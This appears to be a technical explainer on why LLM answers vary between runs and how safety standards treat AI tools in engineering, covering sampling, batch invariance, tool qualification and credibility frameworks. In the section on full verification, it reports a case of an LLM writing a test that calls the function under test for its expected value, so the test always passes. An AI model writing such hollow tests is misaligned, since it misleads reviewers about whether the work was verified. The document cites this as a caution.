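Solver scatter is usually far smaller than the variation between an LLM's answers, but it can also be large. Few engineers would accept a head injury score that more than doubles between runs, whatever software produced it. The more important difference is what changes between runs. In all 16 BMW runs, the program solved the same equations for the same car, at the same speed and with the same materials. Only the rounding differed at the start, so Thole and Mei could trace its effects to one part of the car and one moment in the crash.

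An LLM can solve a different problem from one run to the next, even when the question is the same. If the question about the 6 m beam doesn't say how the ends are held, the LLM may assume on one run that they rotate freely and get 19.2 mm, then assume on the next that they are clamped and get 3.8 mm. Each calculation is correct for the supports it assumes. LLMs also run on parallel processors, where rounding can vary with how a server groups users' requests, but an engineer cannot normally trace a changed assumption back to a rounding error as Thole and Mei did with the rail. Different answers may still be useful if they prompt someone to notice that the question left out the supports.

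Surrogate models fall somewhere in between. They normally repeat their predictions, but Shanmugavelu and colleagues report that neural networks trained to predict forces between atoms varied more than users of conventional quantum-mechanical programs would accept. Their preliminary tests covered training as well as prediction, and training is the more sensitive stage because small differences build up over its many steps.

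Solvers do better in this comparison, but deterministic mode alone is not enough, because it can hide other possible outcomes. An engineer who ran the BMW model only in a fixed order might have seen the rail buckle the same way every time and not learned that it could buckle differently. Thole and Mei recommend deliberately varying the barrier position, part thickness and similar inputs within the limits of real production and testing. If the results stay close together, the engineer can have more confidence in predictions about a design change.

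Even that test will not reveal a mistake that every run repeats, such as the wrong grade of steel for the rail or elements that are too large. An analyst checks the element size by refining the mesh.

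## Why AI tools give different answers to the same question

Suppose an AI tool gives a deflection of 19.2 mm for the 6 m beam on Monday and 3.8 mm on Tuesday. The cause could be the model's settings, the server that runs it, a new version of the model, the documents it received, or something an agent did several steps earlier. An engineer can rule these out in order, starting with the settings that control the random choice of tokens, because most LLMs are designed to vary their answers.

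### Sampling and temperature

At each step an LLM calculates a raw score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads across the tokens.

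Suppose the LLM is answering the earlier question, which leaves out how the beam's ends are held, and has just written "Assume the beam is". To keep the arithmetic short, this example allows only three next tokens. "Pinned" means that both ends rotate freely, "fixed" that both are clamped, and "propped" that one is clamped and the other rotates. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the T = 1 column.

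| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Resulting deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pinned | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 19.2 mm |
| fixed | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 3.8 mm |
| propped | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 | 8.0 mm |

The software then samples a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and picking the token whose share of that range contains the number. At T = 1, the LLM would pick something other than pinned ends in about a third of runs. Two further settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. For example, a top-p of 0.9 would drop "propped" at T = 1 because the other two tokens already account for 91% of the probability, but the LLM could still pick either of those two.

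Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. An engineer can therefore rule out sampling as a cause of different answers by fixing the seed. The alternative is to set the temperature to 0. The formula itself would then divide by zero, so most software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding always gives "pinned", which is right only if the real beam has pinned ends.

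### Server load and batch invariance

If answers still differ at temperature 0, even between requests sent minutes apart, the next thing to suspect is how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that Horace He wrote with the company in September 2025, explains how other people's requests can change an answer. (Inference means running a trained model.)

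The forward pass, the arithmetic that turns input tokens into scores, normally contains no sums that depend on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. When the same GPU multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times, it gets exactly the same result each time. Many people had blamed the different answers on GPU cores finishing, and therefore adding numbers, in an unpredictable order. Early parallel versions of LS-DYNA did add numbers in an unpredictable order.

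The order in which numbers are added can depend on how many requests the server processes together. The server groups requests that arrive close together into a batch and processes them in one forward pass, which uses the GPU more efficiently. In a large batch, each core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. In a small batch there are more cores than rows, so the software may split each row between several cores and then combine their partial sums. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

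The forward pass therefore produces exactly the same output whenever the server runs exactly the same batch. But a user sends only part of the batch, and its size depends on who else is using the service at that moment, so the same question can get different scores. Most standard GPU routines are not batch-invariant, meaning that the result for a request can change with the size of the batch.

Rounding changes the scores very slightly, so at temperature 0 it matters only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. If their order flips, the LLM writes a different token. That token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the answer may also differ.

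Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

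The fix is to add each row in the same order whatever the batch size. Three kinds of operation need it:

- **Normalisation**, which rescales each row, can keep the whole sum for a row on one core, even if other cores are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication** can use a single routine for all sizes. This cost about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library.
- **Attention**, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, often has to split its sums to run fast enough. The software can fix the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. It then divides 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, not four of 250.

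With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, a test of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine.

Later measurements of how much determinism slows LLMs vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for serving LLMs. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones cut the whole server's output by 56%, because all eleven had to use the slower routines. Its alternative generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes tokens where necessary, but only for requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (2026) measured a slowdown of up to 36 times for a single matrix multiplication. It avoids most of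 this by padding every batch to the same shape, since most ordinary routines are consistent when the shape is fixed.

A server can give different answers to the same question even when it has only one user. Many servers save their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when the same text appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change the answers to requests sent one at a time, because it changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass. When an engineer repeats a question to check whether the answers vary, the repetition itself may therefore cause variation.

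### Hardware and number formats

If the answers agree on one machine but not on another, the hardware or the number format is the likely cause. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference) tested four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. It repeated the tests in three number formats, including BF16 (a common 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits of the fraction) and FP32 (which stores 23).

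One of the models was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points (nearly three problems) in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that do not write long working varied by less than 2 points.

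On a larger set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point on over 90% of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy in BF16 varied by only about 1 point, so most of the differences in the text had little effect on how many problems it got right. Some problems may still have switched from right to wrong while others switched from wrong to right.

This study attributes the variation to rounding in parallel sums, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation as an example of an incomplete one. The two findings are compatible. FP32 makes the rounding errors too small to change most choices, and batch-invariant routines keep the order of addition fixed.

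FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied token probabilities, which can shift without changing the text. They ran questions 50 times each on four models and four types of chip, filling the rest of the batch with other questions. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%, and about 1% moved by 5% or more. The large movements were in probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

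This follows from the softmax formula. At T = 1, a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only about 0.1 percentage points. Rounding therefore matters most when the leading tokens have similar probabilities. In the beam example, "pinned" is so much more probable than "fixed" that rounding would hardly ever change the choice at temperature 0.

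Fu and colleagues suggest using the probabilities from a single run to estimate how sensitive an answer is to this kind of variation. That would save many reruns, but they tested only models of up to 12 billion parameters, on a single GPU and in BF16. The evidence on batch size is mixed. Variation grew with larger batches in their tests but with smaller batches in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so it would be unwise to treat either result as a rule.

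### Changes to the model or its documents

If a tool answers a question one way all day Monday and another way all day Tuesday, the provider may have changed the model. A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to different versions over time, while a name that includes a date refers to a single version.

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models and published their materials. Only five studies were complete enough to run, and the researchers could not fully reproduce any of them. One had reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 new runs, the 95% range for the success rate was 45.6% to 55.3%.

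A gap that large is unlikely to come from sampling alone, because the new runs agreed fairly well with one another. But the original study did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from a different model and how much from other differences, such as the software set-up. At least four of the 18 studies also depended on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. OpenAI promises not to change a pinned model (one with a fixed version) in ways that affect its output. Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet clearly shown whether this holds in practice.

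The model may also have received different text. Many assistants search a document store or the web before answering and add the results to the question. If a colleague uploads a revised load schedule on Monday evening that raises the beam's load from 20 to 25 kN per metre, the correct deflection on Tuesday is 24.0 mm, even though the engineer typed the same question. Changes to the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, its list of tools or the provider's instructions can also alter the text. The engineer can check for this by saving the full text the model received each day and comparing the two versions.

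### An agent's early choices

In an agent, any of these differences can grow much larger because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the result of each action becomes part of the LLM's input for the next. A single token can change which tool the agent calls or which value it passes on.

For instance, an agent might describe a beam's supports as "fixed" in the solver's input file in one run and "pinned" in another. With "fixed", the solver correctly returns a deflection of 3.8 mm. Since the client allows 15 mm, the agent tries a lighter section, finds that it also passes, and draws that beam. With "pinned", the solver returns 19.2 mm, and the agent looks for a heavier section. An engineer who compared only the final drawings would see two seemingly unrelated designs, so it is better to compare the logs from the beginning and look for the first step that differs.

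Small differences have more chances to occur in long tasks. If an agent makes 20 choices, and each independently has a 2% chance of differing from the usual one, the chance that all 20 match the usual choices is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

A seed controls only the LLM's random sampling. Web pages can still change and databases can still time out, and a timeout may lead the agent to take different steps. To repeat a run exactly, the software has to replay recorded tool results or work from a saved copy of the files and databases.

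### What users can fix in place

A firm that runs an open model on its own server can control far more of this than a customer of a hosted service.

| Cause | Own server | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Fix the seed, or set the temperature to 0 | Depends on the model |
| Server load | Use a batch-invariant mode | Outside the user's control |
| Hardware and number format | Keep the same GPUs, format and software versions | Outside the user's control |
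| Model version | Keep the model files | Use a specific version name until the provider withdraws it |
| Retrieved documents | Save the text and send it again | The same, if the user's own software does the searching |
| Agent's tools | Replay recorded results | The same, for tools that the user runs |

On a firm's own server, the most important setting is the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, an open-source program for running LLMs. As of late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the mode as beta. Setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1 before starting the program turns it on. The mode needs an NVIDIA GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher, a GPU from one of three AMD Instinct families, or an Intel processor that supports the Triton software. The developers have checked it on many models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open gpt-oss, and warn that turning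 it on may slow the program down.

The mode does not require a temperature of 0. One vLLM example uses a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, so the LLM samples normally but gives the same answer when the same request is repeated. The mode guarantees that the result does not depend on the size of the batch or the order of requests within it. A new GPU model or software version can still change the result, just as a new solver release can.

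Hosted services offer less control, and for some recent models they have removed settings that engineers used to rely on. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which describes an earlier model in the series, says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, so users of that model cannot switch to greedy decoding. Users can still fix the model's name and its effort level, which controls how deeply the model reasons. It is best to set the effort explicitly, because the default is high on Fable 5.2 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so changing models can also change the effort without warning.

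OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic", and a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the set-up behind the model. OpenAI says such changes may happen a few times a year, and that answers can occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, describes some variation under those conditions as "not uncommon". The seed may not be available for much longer. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the older Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated and the newer Responses interface lacks it.

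Other providers make similar promises with similar limits. LangChain, a software library that connects to Google's models, describes reproducibility with a fixed seed there as best effort. Cohere says the same seed will produce the same tokens in consecutive requests, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. These promises are weaker than the guarantees solver vendors give. An engineer who may have to reproduce an answer from a hosted service years later should save the answer itself, along with the version data.

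### Whether to force determinism

When a tool gives repeatable answers, a developer can reproduce a fault while looking for its cause, and an auditor can rerun a request to confirm that the tool produced the answer on file. Determinism also helps with regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything. If a firm reruns 200 test questions after editing a deterministic tool's instructions, any change in the answers is due to the edit.

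Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, accept that determinism is useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits, but oppose making it the default. They argue that an LLM produces a probability distribution, which a single fixed answer hides. In the beam example, greedy decoding gives 19.2 mm every time. An engineer who saw only that answer would not know that the model had given the other two supports a combined probability of a third. A hundred sampled answers would include about 24 of 3.8 mm and nine of 8.0 mm. Joshi and colleagues also report that tests with one fixed answer miss rare failures, and that methods that compare several lines of reasoning lose accuracy without sampling.

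These are good arguments against greedy decoding and against judging a model by a single answer, but they are much weaker against batch-invariant software, which still allows sampling. A firm could run vLLM's deterministic mode at a temperature of 0.7 with seeds from 1 to 100, get up to 100 different answers, see how widely they vary, and reproduce any one of them exactly. For firms with their own servers, the main remaining objection is that this mode runs more slowly. Users of hosted services mostly do not have this choice, though they can ask the same question several times.

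Many engineering tasks do not need identical text. Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, where every character matches, from semantic stability, where the meaning or the result stays the same. Two replies that explain the calculation differently but both give 19.2 mm are equally useful to someone checking a beam. A program that reads the reply automatically may need a fixed format, but even that does not require identical text.

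Determinism also applies only to identical input. Suppose one engineer asks about "a 6 m beam on two supports" and a colleague asks about "a 6 m beam between two walls". Neither has said whether the ends can rotate. The second wording might raise the score of "fixed" from 1 to 2.5 and leave "pinned" at 2. A deterministic model would then give the first engineer 19.2 mm and the colleague 3.8 mm every time, so neither would see any variation by rerunning their own question. In tests of how well models follow instructions, Joshi and colleagues found that models that seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording often failed when the researchers paraphrased or reordered the prompt. An engineer who wants to know how much an answer depends on the wording has to change the wording, and should state the supports in every version.

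## Deciding how much checking a use needs

How people use an AI tool's output determines how much it matters that the output varies or is sometimes wrong. An engineer therefore has to consider the use before the tool, and ask what happens if the output is wrong and what later step would catch the error.

The program that treated 20 kN as the total load on the 6 m beam underestimates the deflection and also the stress, which it gives as 27 MPa instead of 162 MPa. If the engineer only wants a rough size for a first sketch, and a solver will recalculate every beam before anyone orders steel, the mistake only leads to a little redrawing. If the figure goes straight into the construction drawings, someone may choose a beam that is far too light to carry the load.

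Some industries have more later steps that can catch a mistake. A car maker builds and tests prototypes, so a miscalculated stress in a bracket has a fair chance of showing up before the car goes on sale. Most buildings have no prototype, so a review of the calculations may be the last chance to catch a mistake.

### How many errors get past a review

Suppose an AI tool prepares 200 calculations, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones:

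undetected errors = 200 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 2

The tool makes ten errors in 200 calculations and the reviewers find eight, so they miss an average of two per batch. If each calculation independently has a 1% chance of containing an error that the reviewers miss, the chance of at least one missed error in a batch is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The result depends heavily on how attentive the reviewers are. If they catch 80% of the errors in the first hundred calculations but only 50% in the second hundred, the average rises to 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The table gives the average for other catch rates and for a more accurate tool.

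| Share of errors caught | Undetected, if 5% are wrong | Undetected, if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 6 | 1.2 |
| None | 10 | 2 |

A tool that is wrong 1% of the time and gets no review lets through as many errors as one that is wrong 5% of the time and gets a review that catches 80% of its errors. This matters because accuracy may make reviewers careless. They see 19 correct calculations for every wrong one with the less accurate tool and 99 with the more accurate one, so with the latter they might naturally start skimming.

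A second reviewer who also catches 80% would cut the two remaining errors to 0.4, but only if the two people miss different things. If both work from the same out-of-date load schedule, they may both pass the same two beams.

Few firms are likely to know their own catch rate. A firm can estimate it by planting 20 known errors among the calculations, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counting how many they find. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, including omissions, or the estimate will be too high.

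### Tool qualification in three standards

Safety standards contain more formal versions of the same two questions. The answers determine whether a software tool needs qualification, meaning documented evidence that people can rely on it for a stated use.

**ISO 26262**, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, grades two things. Tool impact (TI) is whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. Tool error detection (TD) is how confident the firm can be that something will prevent or catch the fault. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, from a company that sells chip-design software, gives the definitions. Together the two grades determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

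| | TD1: high confidence of detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1:** no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2:** any other case | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools need qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1. The standard offers four methods: a documented history of successful use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool against the requirements of the use, and development of the tool to a safety standard. Its recommendations depend on the tool's level and on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle function would be. *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, by the software company itemis, notes that the last two methods are preferable for the most demanding cases.

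The level applies to a particular use of the tool, not to the tool itself. Siemens warns that suppliers sometimes advertise a tool as having "achieved" TCL2, which makes no sense because the buyer's process might put the same tool at TCL1 or TCL3. The firm using the tool is responsible for the classification, even if it buys a qualification kit from the supplier.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes by what their output can affect. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the finished program. A T2 tool helps test or verify the program, so a fault in it could hide a defect but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the program.

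DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has a companion document on tools called DO-330. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity the standard requires and nobody verifies its output in the prescribed way. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the trigger more simply as relying on a tool's output without full manual verification. Of the five qualification levels, the strictest applies to tools that could insert an error into software whose failure would be catastrophic, and the lightest applies to tools that could only fail to detect an error.

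### The same LLM, classified twice

Suppose the control software for a car's electric motor has to cut the power before a component overheats. Engineers set the cut-off temperature from a thermal simulation, and an LLM drafts the solver's 200 input files, one for each driving condition. If the LLM enters 5 W of heat where the data sheet gives 50 W, the simulation will underestimate the component's temperature and the engineers may set the cut-off too high. The LLM can therefore affect safety, so it is classed as TI2 however the firm checks it.

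In the first arrangement, an engineer compares every value in every file with the drawings and data sheets, looks for anything missing, and confirms the predicted temperatures with a separate calculation. The firm can reasonably argue for TD1, so the LLM is at TCL1 and needs no qualification.

In the second arrangement, the engineer checks a random 20 of the 200 files. If ten files are wrong, the sample will contain one of them on average, and the other nine will go through even if the engineer catches every error in the sample. A firm that found one bad file would presumably check the rest, but there is about a 34% chance that the sample contains no bad files. This is TD3, and the LLM is at TCL3 although neither the model nor its output has changed.

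| Standard | Every file independently checked | Spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: qualification |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T3 |
| DO-178C with DO-330, for an aircraft | No qualification | Qualification, if the drafting replaces or reduces a required activity |

The tool's IEC 61508 class stays the same because the class depends on where the output goes, and the cut-off temperature ends up in the control software. Checking still counts under that standard as a measure for controlling the tool's faults.

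The second result could change if the firm later measures the component's temperature on a test bench under all 200 conditions. The firm could then argue for TD2, or even TD1, with only spot checks on the files. Testing only the three hottest conditions would support a weaker argument, because incorrect input files may have led the engineers to pick the wrong three.

The first result is also open to challenge, because ISO 26262 does not define the high confidence needed for TD1 as a percentage. If the engineer catches only 80% of the wrong files, two in every ten will get through, and it would be hard to call that TD1 for a motor that could catch fire. A firm that claims TD1 because "an engineer checks everything" should know what share of the wrong files that engineer finds.

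### Why LLMs are hard to qualify

The firm could instead try to qualify the LLM to avoid the checking. Qualification evidence normally describes a fixed version of a tool with specified behaviour and includes tests that give the same result when repeated, and LLMs fit all of these expectations badly.

**A fixed version** is essential because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a firm reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, operating environment, requirements and qualification level are unchanged. If any of these changes, the firm has to analyse which parts of the old evidence still hold. Siemens likewise rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions of a tool. A firm that uses a hosted LLM may not know when the provider has changed the set-up behind it.

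This requirement is also hard to meet with conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors by mathematical reasoning, states that the program may need requalification with each release that changes its capabilities.

**Specified behaviour** is the harder requirement. DO-330 requires a document that states what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, and tests then check the tool against it. Such a document is easy to write for a program that converts millimetres to metres, but an LLM that drafts solver input accepts any sentence an engineer might type, and nobody can list the correct response to each one. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, lists the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour among the main problems of verifying AI. The text is available as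 the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

An assessor can check the supplier's evidence by rerunning the tests if they are repeatable. When an LLM's answers vary, one passed test shows only that it can produce the right file, so the firm has to measure how often it does.

For this reason, some people who work on aviation software doubt that AI tools can currently be qualified. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argues in the slides *AI-Based Tooling* that probabilistic results do not really fit qualification, and that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, describes DO-330 qualification as "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommends tracing and reviewing everything they generate. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells a product for this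 tracing and review.

The conclusion is probably right for general-purpose LLMs, but more because there is no specification to check their output against than because the output varies. A firm that runs an open model on its own server can largely solve the problems of version and repeatability by keeping the model files and turning on a batch-invariant mode. The LLM would then draft the same file every time, but the firm would still have no specification to show that the file is right. Charrier also asks in the slides whether anyone can estimate the tool's false positives and false negatives, and that question would remain even if the output never varied.

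Narrowing the task makes qualification more plausible. If the LLM only has to copy twelve values from a standard data sheet into a form, the firm can specify the correct result for each sheet and test the LLM on many sheets. This is close to the third method in ISO 26262, validation for a particular use. The firm would still need an assessor willing to accept a measured error rate as evidence.

### Does full verification make qualification unnecessary?

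A firm that verifies every output can argue that it doesn't need to qualify the tool, and the standards mostly support this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) agrees, writing in a discussion paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Where people rely on an output without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. itemis also recommends improving the surrounding process first, because the cheapest option is a process designed well enough to make qualification unnecessary.

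The reply is sound, but "fully" and "independently" are hard conditions to meet. Full verification has to cover omissions like those in the requirements engineers' diagrams. To find a missing heat source, the engineer has to start from the drawings and look for each source in the input file.

Independence can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Seres describes an LLM that writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test should compare the function's result with a known correct value, but the LLM's version gets that value by calling the same function, so it passes whatever the function does. A reviewer who counted passing tests would miss the problem. A human review can fail in the same way if the engineer reads the LLM's explanation first and then checks the file against it.

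Software can do much of the checking, but if the firm relies on a program to compare all 200 files with the data sheets, that program now performs the verification and may itself need qualification. This is usually still worthwhile, because a script that compares two lists of numbers has a clear specification and gives the same result every time, so it is much easier to qualify than an LLM. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for defence software in general: "use automatically verified evidence, when possible, not manually vetted documents". The report declines to recommend how to use AI, because the technology is changing too fast, but says this advice should hold anyway.

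When people do the checking, their attention limits how much they can check. EASA's paper cautions that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself, and that people may trust a system's output too much or too little.

If fully checking the tool's output would take as much work as doing the job by hand, the firm can give the tool a narrower task, add a physical test later, or not use the tool for that job.

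### Credibility: is the result good enough for the decision?

Tool qualification addresses whether a tool's mistakes could go undetected. A firm also has to judge whether a simulation result is good enough for the decision that depends on it, whether a person or a tool prepared the input. Two American frameworks address this second question, and both require more evidence when the risk is higher.

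ASME published V&V 40 in 2018 for simulations of medical devices, though the method works more widely. A team using the standard first writes down the question to be answered and the context of use, which is the exact role of the model in answering it. The team then judges the model's risk from model influence, which is how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk requires more rigorous verification and validation.

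For the 6 m beam, the question might be whether the floor's deflection will stay within the client's limit of 15 mm. If the contractor will load a trial section of the floor and measure its deflection, the model has little influence, and a quick check may be enough. If the model provides the only evidence, its influence is high. The consequence is moderate in both cases, because too much deflection is more likely to crack plaster than to hurt anyone. If the question is whether the beam will break, the consequence is severe and the same model needs much better evidence.

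V&V 40 divides the evidence into separate factors, and the team sets a goal for each. One factor is use error, which covers mistakes in setting up the model or reading its results. Entering the wrong load is a use error whether an analyst or an LLM does it. A team that already checks analysts' input files thoroughly can start with those checks, although an LLM's mistakes may differ from an analyst's.

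NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, also weighs the influence of the results against the consequences of the decision. It then grades the credibility of the results from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data, how sensitive the results are to changes in the input, and the model's history of use. Separate grades are useful because they show a weakness in one factor even when the others score well. For example, a surrogate model retrained last month might do well on validation but have almost no history of use.

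Both frameworks leave a lot to judgement, so two teams could grade the same model differently. ASME and NASA also wrote them with physics-based simulations in mind, so a firm has to decide for itself where to count variation between an LLM's runs. Even so, writing down the context of use prevents the common mistake of letting a result prepared for a first sketch end up in the final design.

### Rules for AI tools and rules for AI in products

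Many of the new AI safety rules cover AI inside a product, such as a network that recognises pedestrians for a car's brakes. Nobody can check each of that network's outputs before the car acts on it, so the rules concentrate on training data, robustness and monitoring in service. These rules do not apply to AI that helps engineers with a design. If an LLM drafts an input file, for example, someone can check the file before it is used.

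TR 5469 assigns usage levels A1 and A2 to AI inside a safety-related system, and B1 and B2 to AI that engineers use only while developing one. It is guidance, with no binding requirements. For the least understood class of AI technology, it states that nobody yet knows a set of methods that reduces the risk enough, and this applies to development tools as well as products.

A fuller document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being drafted. BSI, the British standards body, says its scope includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The catalogue entry for the document's third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

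| Document | AI as a development tool? | AI inside a product? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Yes, as for any tool | No | Published in 2011, before LLMs |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes | Yes | Published in 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Yes | Yes | Still a draft in June 2026 |
| EASA's work on AI tools | Yes | No | A discussion paper in September 2026, not a rule |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not its main subject | Yes, in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
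| SAE ARP6983/ED-324 | No | Yes, in aircraft and ground systems | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | No | Yes, in aviation | Proposal, comments closed in March 2026 |

ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint standard on machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By late October 2026, the target listed on EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, was 31 December 2026.

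EASA is working on products and tools separately. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that its first proposed AI regulations cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that a second proposal will adapt these regulations to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

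For now, a firm that uses an LLM in safety-related development has to apply the general tool rules, which were written for conventional software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* still refers to the 2011 edition of DO-330. Complying with a product standard such as ISO/PAS 8800 would not determine whether the firm's drafting tool needs qualification.

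### What a signature commits the engineer to

Most structural calculations fall outside these tool standards and rely instead on an engineer's signature or seal. Under ASCE's policy, the signer remains responsible for AI-assisted work.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion of the society's Board of Ethical Review, applies this to the case of an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who used AI for two jobs. The first was a report on a groundwater contaminant. Engineer A checked it thoroughly, comparing the key facts with journal articles. The board had no complaint about the checking, but it objected that Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.

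The second job was a set of design documents for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A gave these only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and the absence of safety features required by local regulations. The board concluded that sealing the drafting tool's output without proper control was unethical, though using the tool was not unethical in itself. It also held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work done by a person.

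The board was less clear about disclosure. Its discussion suggests that the AI contributed enough to warrant telling the client, but it concluded that Engineer A had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it. It added that engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

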